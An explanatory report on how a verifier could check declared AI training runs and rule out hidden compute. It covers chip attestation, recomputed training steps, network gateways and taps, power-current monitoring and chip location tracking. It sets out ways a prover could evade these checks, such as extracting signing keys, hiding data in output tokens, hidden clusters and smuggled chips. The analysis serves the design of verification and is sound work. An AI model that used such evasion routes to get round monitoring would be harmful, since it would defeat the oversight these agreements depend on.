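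Checking a compute limit should be much cheaper, because a large violation affects many steps. If the prover secretly trained on twice the declared data, half the steps would use undeclared examples. Checking the inputs of seven random steps would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that did. The researchers estimate that the check would cost $15,000 to $25,000. It relies on the network monitors to count the steps, since the prover could otherwise leave the extra ones out of its record.

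### What the design leaves out

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models. The sub-networks used for each token depend on the data, so the specification can't list the exact computation in advance. To cover these models, the prover would have to commit to which sub-networks were used for every token.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because the model generates its own training data by making random choices. The prover would have to record the random seeds to reproduce each answer, and would also have to prove how it scored the answers. The researchers suggest starting with tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

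Training across several data centres is also outside the design, partly because different organisations may control the links between them.

The network monitors can't see NVLink traffic either. In the example run, tensor parallelism accounts for about 94% of the data each GPU sends, and all of it stays on NVLink. The prover's own hashes would be the only record of those exchanges. The researchers suggest that a TEE on the GPU could hash the traffic, but that would make the design depend on NVIDIA's hardware after all, and NVIDIA's confidential computing doesn't currently offer this feature.

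### Re-running samples inside a TEE

A verifier could instead have the prover recompute the samples on attested GPUs. The prover would load the recorded weights, data and program into a TEE running software that both sides had reviewed. That software would check the hashes, repeat the step and release only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues consider confidential computing and a trusted cluster as ways to keep such checks private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also proposes re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.

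Recomputing sampled steps would take far less compute than a zero-knowledge proof. Repeating one full step of the example run would take about 28 H100-hours, plus the slowdown from confidential mode. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a step with the much smaller batch would take 1,024 GPUs seven hours, or about 7,200 GPU-hours. Re-running 3,200 full steps would use about 0.34% of the original training compute.

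Recomputing samples is difficult because one copy of the 405-billion-parameter model occupies 16 servers during training, and nobody has published an attested training run on more than one server. If the values that pass between layers were recorded, the verifier could check one layer at a time, and a layer's 3.2 billion weights easily fit in one server.

The verifier would still have to trust the chipmakers and prevent physical tampering. But the two sides could jointly guard a few replay servers much more easily than the 2,048 servers in the run.

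In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a working system that records and replays training steps, which they tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With two GPUs and 1% of updates checked, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system could detect undeclared training data and the removal of declared data. However, the checks run on the trainer's own machine, controlled by an obfuscated program that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't alter. That assumption may be enough for comparing academic models, but a state might well be able to alter the program. Running it inside an attested TEE would make this harder.

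### The cost of proving every step

Zero-knowledge proofs have progressed from training very small networks to fine-tuning fairly large models. *zkDL* (2023) could prove an update to a 10-million-parameter network in under a second. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning now takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though LoRA updates far fewer weights than full training does.

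The proof takes a lot of computing resources because it uses a kind of whole-number arithmetic that GPUs handle much less efficiently than ordinary training, and because it has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only by working through the layers one at a time.

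Repeating the training is much more efficient than verifying it with a zero-knowledge proof. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that its method, which relies on a trusted third party to redo the training, is about 220 times more efficient than such a proof for VGG-11, an older image model.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model. They instead prove how well the finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the weights. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of training, but the proof doesn't show what data or how much compute went into the model.

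According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would cost about 5×10^5 times as much as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their own overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude lower. The comparison is misleading because their 2 to 10% overhead covers running the training deterministically and keeping the records, and they prove only a small sample of the work. At their price of about $14,000 per step, proving all 930,000 steps would cost about $13 billion, or 130 times the training budget. Sampling avoids most of the cost of zero-knowledge proofs, but the verifier might miss a violation.

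### Whether custom hardware would take longer

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their 36-month timeline with the six to ten years they expect for custom verification chips. But the 36 months would end with a proof of concept, while the longer estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. They also object that a few companies control the design of existing secure hardware, but their own design needs special hardware too. Its strongest version uses a network monitor that outsiders can inspect and that can hash at least 400 gigabits a second, and they list an open design for such a monitor as an unsolved problem.

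Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about hardware. They think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, the separate guarantee processor, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That estimate excludes the time to install it across a large cluster. Baker and colleagues think security features built into the AI chips themselves could give a verifier the fullest view of what the chips do, but they warn that a rival state may not trust the suppliers.

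Developers could start keeping the necessary records before either approach is ready. Shavit suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts and help each other check them. This wouldn't rule out a secret model, but it would show whether the method works on real training runs.

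## Monitoring the cluster's network links and physical boundary

If the prover can make its chips sign false reports, attestation proves nothing about the run. A verifier who fears this can look for evidence outside the chips by monitoring the building that houses them and the cables leading out of it.

### Why a state might distrust the chips

Every device report depends on keys that NVIDIA creates, so the company could help a prover forge a report, and a government might order it to. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would have good reason to worry about this, while American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would worry more about the operator, which has physical control of the chips.

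According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's confidential mode protects against basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between a GPU and the host CPU, but not against sophisticated ones. That limit is reasonable for customers of a reputable cloud company, but not for an inspector facing a hostile state. Researchers have broken protections of this kind. A prover that extracted a GPU's signing key could produce valid attestation reports for that GPU using ordinary software on any computer.

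Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that no known technique can image a finished chip's tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying the chip. Inspectors could take a sample apart but couldn't prove that the remaining chips were identical to it.

Inspectors can make on-chip evidence considerably stronger by recording the chips' keys on delivery, sealing the servers and watching them with cameras. A seal shows afterwards that someone opened a server, though it doesn't stop them from doing so. Harack and colleagues also suggest challenging the hardware every few seconds, so that the prover can't take a chip away to work on it without missing a challenge. This assumes that the prover hasn't already copied the key.

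States could also jointly oversee chip manufacture, which would address doubts about NVIDIA itself. But Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to resist, because inspectors would see valuable trade secrets. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design or manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

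### Enclosing the whole cluster

The alternative is to treat the cluster as one sealed enclosure. The verifier checks what hardware is inside and what data crosses the boundary, without having to rely on the chips for either check.

Harack and colleagues consider enclosures of several sizes, from a single chip up to a data centre. The larger ones make different demands on inspectors:

| Enclosure | Contents | Inspectors' work |
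|---|---|---|
| Pod | Dozens to hundreds of chips that work closely together | Check the hardware inside, monitor the enclosure and possibly attend every repair |
| Shipping container | One or more pods, which the prover can move to a secret location | Check the hardware in a shared facility before it leaves, and again after any repair |
| Data centre | Every server in the building | Check the building and equipment thoroughly at the start, then return for hardware changes and surprise inspections |

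The container is a speculative idea for military computers. It would work poorly for a large training run because the containers would have to exchange gradients.

For the example run, the data centre is the most convenient boundary. If each pod of 128 GPUs held one copy of the model, the pods would have to exchange gradients at each step. Scher and Thiergart calculate that this takes about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction per pod. A boundary around the whole building keeps all of that traffic inside. Only the training data has to come in, at about 6 megabytes a second under their assumption of 17 bits per token.

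A data centre has far more places than a pod to hide a transmitter or an extra cable. Harack and colleagues propose overlapping sensors, such as cameras and acoustic detectors, which could detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute. They warn that hidden devices are getting smaller and harder to find.

Inspectors might also have to attend about six repairs a day for a run like Llama 3.1 405B, and up to 80 a day on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

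A training run could work without an outside network connection. The 15.6 trillion tokens for the example run take up about 33 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives. The prover could bring the drives in under supervision and disconnect the building before training starts. Harack and colleagues caution that such an air gap is much harder to achieve than it seems, because inspectors have to rule out radio signals, sound and people carrying data out.

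Another proposal is a boundary that encrypts everything leaving the building with keys from both sides. Neither side could then read the finished weights alone, so the verifier could withhold its key until it had completed its checks.

### A gateway that both sides can watch

Most operators would want to keep a network connection. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would record everything passing through it:

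1. The gateway covers every link between the data centre and the outside world. It sits just inside the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic.
2. It overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender could use to hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing.
3. It hashes the contents of the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
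4. The prover stores the full contents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hashes and repeats the computation that produced it. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

To overwrite packets safely, the gateway needs random numbers that neither side controls. Each side's device commits to a number before receiving the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

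The design is most unusual in not needing a processor that both sides trust. The prover worries that the gateway might leak the prover's secrets to the verifier, and the verifier worries that the prover might have rigged the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put passive splitters on the important fibres. Each splitter diverts part of the light to a second receiver and contains no software that anyone could reprogram. The prover uses its copy to check that the verifier receives correct hashes and nothing else. The prover controls a device that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't altered them.

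This solves the trust problem for the gateway but not for the facility that repeats the computations, which also has processors. Cankaya and colleagues leave that facility's design to other research, though they suggest that it could use untrusted hardware behind similar taps. Both sides also have to be confident that data can't leave the building any other way, which the paper assumes but doesn't establish.

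The prover also worries that a short message is easy to guess from its hash, because the verifier could hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues suggest hashing at least ten tokens at a time to make guessing impractical.

The gateway is still a design and has not been tested as a physical device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and a single 100-gigabit link would need about 2,500 times that speed. Cankaya and colleagues point to existing equipment that already processes traffic this fast. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

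### What the records would cost

The storage estimate is for a data centre that serves customers rather than training models. It assumes 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent out in its own 200-byte message. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of messages. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the prover's storage would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

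That price covers only the drives, with no backup copy. But sending one token per message is extremely wasteful, and Cankaya and colleagues think better data management could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

A training run would need much less. Its 33 terabytes of data enter the cluster once, and the finished weights take up 810 gigabytes. Even if the gateway hashed every 1,500 bytes separately, the verifier would have to store less than a terabyte of hashes.

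### Why blocking exports doesn't block the work

The gateway limits what the prover can take out of the building but, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly stop the GPUs inside from doing undeclared work. The prover could train a secret model, keep it in the building and remove it if the agreement collapsed. It could also use the model there and send out only the model's most valuable conclusions, which might be very short.

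Data could also leak through permitted traffic. A language model's outputs vary slightly even when nobody is cheating, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed could then leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. A cluster that only trains sends out far less data in which to hide anything, and the verifier can check that any exported weights match a hash in the run record.

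### Taps on the links between servers

To detect undeclared work that never leaves the building, the verifier has to monitor the cluster from inside. Taps on the network links between servers could hash the data that GPUs exchange, and the verifier could compare a sample of these hashes with recomputed training steps. Training a second large model would produce a lot of traffic that matched no declared step.

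In the example run, each GPU sends about 13.7 gigabytes over the network per step. If a tap hashed each GPU's traffic for a step as one block, the hashes for the whole run would take up about 490 gigabytes. Storing the traffic would take about 209,000 petabytes, or €3.7 billion worth of hard drives, so the prover would have to recreate the data by repeating parts of the training.

The hashing hardware looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could use 13% of its circuits to hash 410 gigabits a second, slightly more than one 400-gigabit network card can send. Buying one chip for each GPU in the example run would cost about $66 million, not including the taps.

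Such taps would miss work that stays inside a server. A server's eight GPUs could train a small model or generate synthetic data while communicating only over NVLink, and all 2,048 servers could do this separately. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. They also list as unsolved the more basic problem of showing from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the claimed workload.

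### Making a cluster unfit for large training

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips could also make undeclared training impractically slow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions. In one, chips come in fixed pods with fast internal links and very little outside bandwidth. In the other, regulators set an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect or how much data they can exchange.

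Scher and Thiergart work through an example with pods of 128 H100s and a 405-billion-parameter model:

| Use of the link between pods | Bandwidth in each direction |
|---|---|
| Exchanging gradients at every training step | 131 GB/s |
| Exchanging them 100 times less often and compressing them 100-fold | 13.1 MB/s |
| Receiving text for the model to process | 85 KB/s |
| Proposed cap | 125 KB/s |

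The cap leaves enough bandwidth for text but would make even the kind of training that needs less bandwidth about 100 times slower. Splitting the model's layers among pods wouldn't get around the cap. The Llama run processed 2.6 million tokens a second, but Scher and Thiergart calculate that a very deep model trained this way could process only about 1,250, even if better methods cut its traffic 100-fold.

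Inspectors could check the network equipment and watch it with cameras, without seeing any of the prover's code. But loading the model over such a slow link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let pods use a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to know what the pods sent each other at those times.

The cap can't apply within the declared run, which needs fast links. It would be more useful in the prover's other data centres, which the prover might claim are serving customers. A cap there would be good evidence against a single large training run but not against many smaller ones. In a year, a pod of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.6×10^24 operations, or 4% of the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Pods could also generate synthetic text for another model, since the cap leaves enough bandwidth to send text.

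A cap on the link out of the building has a narrower margin. The declared run needs about 6 megabytes of training data a second, while an outside cluster might be able to contribute with only 13.1 megabytes a second. The verifier would have to check the traffic's contents as well as its volume, or have the prover load the data in advance. The margin could shrink further because researchers are still working on training with less communication, as in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026).

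### Measuring the current that a GPU draws

A sensor on the power supply can provide evidence about work that never leaves a server. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded its current during inference and idle periods. A statistical model learned these patterns and flagged anything that looked different. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The verifier owns the probe, so the evidence doesn't depend on NVIDIA's keys or firmware.

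Kimpson also reports on two other 2026 studies, which trained classifiers on examples of both permitted and prohibited work. The classifiers reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detected much less of the training when the operator disguised it in certain ways that weren't in those examples.

Monitoring a whole run like this would be difficult. If every GPU in the example run raised false alarms at the rate in Kimpson's test, the verifier would get about one every two seconds. The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters. A bigger problem is that the declared work in a training run is itself training, so the verifier would have to tell one training job from another. Kimpson distinguished training from inference but didn't try to distinguish between training jobs.

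The method also needs a recording of only the declared work. If the prover secretly trained a model while the verifier made that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training.

### Combining chip reports with outside monitoring

Device reports are better evidence of what the chips are, while outside monitoring is better evidence of what they exchange.

| Claim | Device reports | Monitoring of links and the building |
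|---|---|---|
| The chips are genuine | Direct evidence, if the keys are safe | Inspectors can identify and count the hardware but can't see inside the chips |
| The chips are in the right state | Direct evidence | No evidence |
| The attested chips are the ones working together | Evidence only if they also cover the connections | Internal taps show which servers exchange data |
| The chips ran the declared program | Need evidence about the software and data | Recorded hashes have to match recomputed steps |
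| The chips did nothing else | Need proof that the attested software blocks all other work | Internal taps can reveal large undeclared jobs, and outside taps limit exports |
| No other chips contributed | No evidence | Evidence only about contributions through known links |

Combining device attestation with network and physical monitoring would make some kinds of cheating much harder. If the prover copied a GPU's key and used it in another building to answer challenges, the answers would have to pass through the gateway, which would record them. If the prover hid the device with the copied key in the same building, inspectors counting the servers could find one too many. Attestation can also protect the monitoring. For example, attested software could show that a GPU ran only declared work while the verifier recorded its electrical current.

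To show that the chips did nothing else, the verifier would have to account for nearly all their time. It could recompute a sample of the declared steps, estimate how long the full set should have taken, and compare that with the length of the run. This requires knowing how fast the GPUs could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. If GPUs capable of 43% utilisation ran the declared training at 38%, about 12% of their time would be free. In the example run, that would be enough for another 5×10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold.

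Harack and colleagues outline a system that would collect both kinds of evidence, with one set of hashes coming from confidential computing on the chips and another from the network equipment. The prover would later send its data to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected, and the centre would check the data against both sets of hashes. They know of no existing system that does this.

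If traffic between servers is encrypted, a tap on the link hashes encrypted data, and nobody can check what those hashes represent without the keys. Cankaya and colleagues would have the prover store the keys, but a prover that could read them during training could use them to add unattested machines to the run. Harack and colleagues suggest that the TEEs generate separate keys for each job, so that revealing them later wouldn't expose a chip's permanent key. The TEEs could then release the keys to the neutral data centre after the connections close.

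## Ruling out compute that was never declared

A verifier can account for every chip in a sealed data centre and still underestimate a model's total compute, because some of the training may have happened elsewhere.

### Why device reports can't show that the list is complete

A model's training compute has two parts:

total compute = compute on the listed chips + compute on all other chips

Device reports are evidence only about declared compute. A hidden cluster returns no reports, so even a perfect set gives the verifier no reason to think that the amount of undeclared compute is small. The prover can sign a statement that its list is complete. This only repeats the claim, though it may make a lie easier to punish later.

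Suppose a developer attests a run of 8×10^24 FLOP from the first step to the last, but the model had already received 5×10^24 FLOP of training on another cluster. Every device report is true, and the run record contains the correct hash of the starting weights. A regulator who adds up the compute in the record finds it below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the real total is 1.3×10^25. At the efficiency of the Llama 3.1 405B run, the undeclared training would take about 4 million H100-hours, or 83 days on 2,048 H100s.

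The verifier can close this gap by checking where the starting weights came from, but compute can go undeclared in four other places.

Undeclared chips in the same building are the easiest to find, because inspectors can count servers and trace cables. Chips at another site are harder to find. If they contribute gradients to the declared run, recomputing a few of its steps should expose them, but they could also train a separate model that the prover uses later.

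Recomputation doesn't reveal hidden chips that generate training data, because the declared steps will repeat correctly wherever the text came from. A 405-billion-parameter model would have to generate about 6.2 trillion tokens to use 5×10^24 FLOP, and all that text would fit on one hard drive. Under the EU's guidelines, the developer should count this compute if the data is private.

Finally, some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's A100, can't attest at all. A verifier can ban such chips from the declared cluster, but the prover can still use them elsewhere.

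### How training across distant sites changes the problem

Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, using its own fast network. A prover with hidden sites would get more use from methods that work over ordinary connections, such as DiLoCo. In these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, so they exchange far less data.

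Published results with these methods are well below frontier scale. Google DeepMind used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, or a tenth of the missing compute in the example. A state with good chips and its own fibre could probably do considerably better.

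Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because the machines that generate answers only need to receive weights and send back text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, using contributors' GPUs around the world.

| Source of missing compute | Effect of training across distant sites | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Other chips in the same building | Almost none | Counting servers and monitoring internal links |
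| Chips at other sites | Large, because many small sites can act as one | Recomputed steps, if the chips add gradients, and chip registers |
| Earlier weights | Large, because scattered chips can train them and the prover can bring them in as one file | A seed for the starting weights, or a record of the earlier training |
| Another model's outputs | Small, because sites that generate text never needed fast links | Records of where the data came from |
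| Accelerators that can't attest | Moderate, because older chips can contribute from wherever they are | Inspections and production records |

Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. This is partly why they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

### Following chips from the factory

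Someone who knows how many chips exist can work out how many are missing:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips confirmed destroyed

Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres to support this kind of accounting. A state could evade it by making chips in secret or stockpiling chips that the rules allow. But only a few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Ansari warns that this may be changing.

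Existing sales records are a poor substitute. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Smugglers can divert it at any of these stages. By one estimate, they brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

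That number is very uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise gives 50% and 90% as possible values for the undetected share, and the true total would be five times as high at 90% as at 50%. But even 1% of the estimated chips could supply the missing 5×10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, if they were all H100s and one organisation controlled them.

### What a location check can establish

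Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET reviewed five ways to locate a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of at most one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometres of the server. The prover can delay an answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. Several servers can narrow down the location. Scher and Thiergart point out that the method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because another device could then answer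 from the approved place.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software-only location verification looks feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central chip register. CSET compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. But CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse in the same city.

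A location check also does not show what a chip is doing. The 2,048 H100s in the example could stay at an approved address and pass every check for all 83 days.

### US legislation and NVIDIA's tracking software

As of 3 December 2026, Congress hadn't passed a law requiring location checks. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that day that lawmakers were considering several chip bills and might add them to the annual defence bill. The head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

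The Chip Security Act deals with chip location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism that can show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The mechanism could be ping-based or consist of periodic site audits. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrived. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user.

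For verifying a training run, the bigger gap is that these requirements cover only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. An American developer could run an undeclared cluster in the United States without setting off any of these checks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, publicly called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though he has nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

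NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of what is needed to rule out undeclared compute. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement will start.

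This coverage is small compared with the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, and a smuggler has no reason to install the tool. The new rule doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to developers that own their data centres. The records support audits by the US Commerce Department, so inspectors from another country would depend on the US government to share them.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

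Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The inspectors would need the host state's consent and would have to know where the data centres are.

Cloud companies' billing records can help, since they already show who used how many chips and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approaches a regulatory threshold. But these records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split its work among several providers.

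Software can also use power, network and processor data to recognise AI training. Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten types of model. If that meant a 5% false-alarm rate, checking 10,000 jobs that aren't AI training would produce 500 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when the customer disguises the training, and accuracy falls when the work is spread across providers.

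Evidence from outside a building is weaker still. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,048 H100s would need about 2.6 megawatts before cooling. A utility would notice that load but couldn't tell whether the site was training a model or simulating the climate. If the GPUs were spread over 16 sites, each site would draw only about 160 kilowatts. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson's experiment provides one for a probe on a single GPU, but inspectors would have to find a server before they could attach a probe to it.

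Infrared images can show the heat from a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. They give national intelligence agencies a larger role, because informants and intercepted communications could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above.

### If every published model matches a verified run

Another approach starts from the models that developers release. Training a large model costs a lot of money, and a developer normally recovers it by selling or publishing the result. If the weights of every released model match the final hash of a verified run, any large hidden run would have produced a model that nobody released, and the argument is that few developers would pay for such a run.

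The argument is somewhat convincing for a company that depends on sales. A verifier would have to check models that developers offer only through an online service, since outsiders can't access the weights to hash them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using TEEs to show that the weights in an evaluation are the same as those in deployment. This method could also link the service to a verified run.

But a match shows only where the last part of the training took place. The model in the example would match its run record even though the record omits 5×10^24 FLOP. The argument therefore must assume that the verifier has also checked the starting weights and the training data.

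It is weakest for models that developers keep for internal use. A company can use an unpublished model to write code, do research or teach a smaller model. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had used a much larger model, Behemoth, to teach the models it was releasing. Behemoth wasn't secret, but it shows that an unreleased model can be commercially useful. A state might want a model for its military or intelligence services and never intend to publish it.

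The effect of internal use is easy to calculate. Let h be the verifier's initial estimate of the probability of a hidden run, and k the probability that the developer would keep the resulting model internal. If every published model turns out to match, the probability of a hidden run becomes:

h × k / (h × k + 1 − h)

If h is 10% and the developer would keep the model internal only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 2%. If the developer would do so 90% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9%, so the verifier has learned almost nothing.

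Internal models do carry another risk for the developer, because the more employees use one, the more people can report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, but say how well they work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

### Which limit on compute a verifier can support

The claim "at most X on these chips" needs the least evidence, because attested chip-hours are enough to set a ceiling. The attested run in the example would take about 6.5 million H100-hours, which gives a ceiling of 2.3×10^25 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, well above the EU's threshold. Lowering the ceiling to near 8×10^24 FLOP would require a trustworthy count of operations and proof that the chips did no other work.

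The claim "at least X on these chips" requires evidence that the work took place. A signed training log and recomputed samples could provide that evidence if the verifier can also establish that the attested chips did the work. So far, researchers have tested the necessary methods only on small systems.

A verifier can't use device reports to establish that total compute was "at most X anywhere", and for limits near 10^25 FLOP the outside evidence isn't good enough either. The attested run leaves a margin of 2×10^24 FLOP below the threshold. Running at full speed, 64 H100s, or eight servers, could use up that margin in a year. At the efficiency of the Llama run, it would take about 185 H100s. If a register covered a million H100s and 99.9% of them were accounted for, the remaining thousand could perform about 1.1×10^25 FLOP in a year at that efficiency.

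Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of unregistered compute to remain, but think this probably wouldn't prevent states from governing the most powerful models. Their view is more plausible when the compute cap is higher. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a hidden cluster would need about 32,000 H100s running at full speed for a year to reach the cap alone. Chip registers and intelligence agencies are much more likely to find a cluster of that size than to find eight servers. The verifier would still be estimating the likelihood that such a cluster exists, and should report that estimate separately from what the chips attested.
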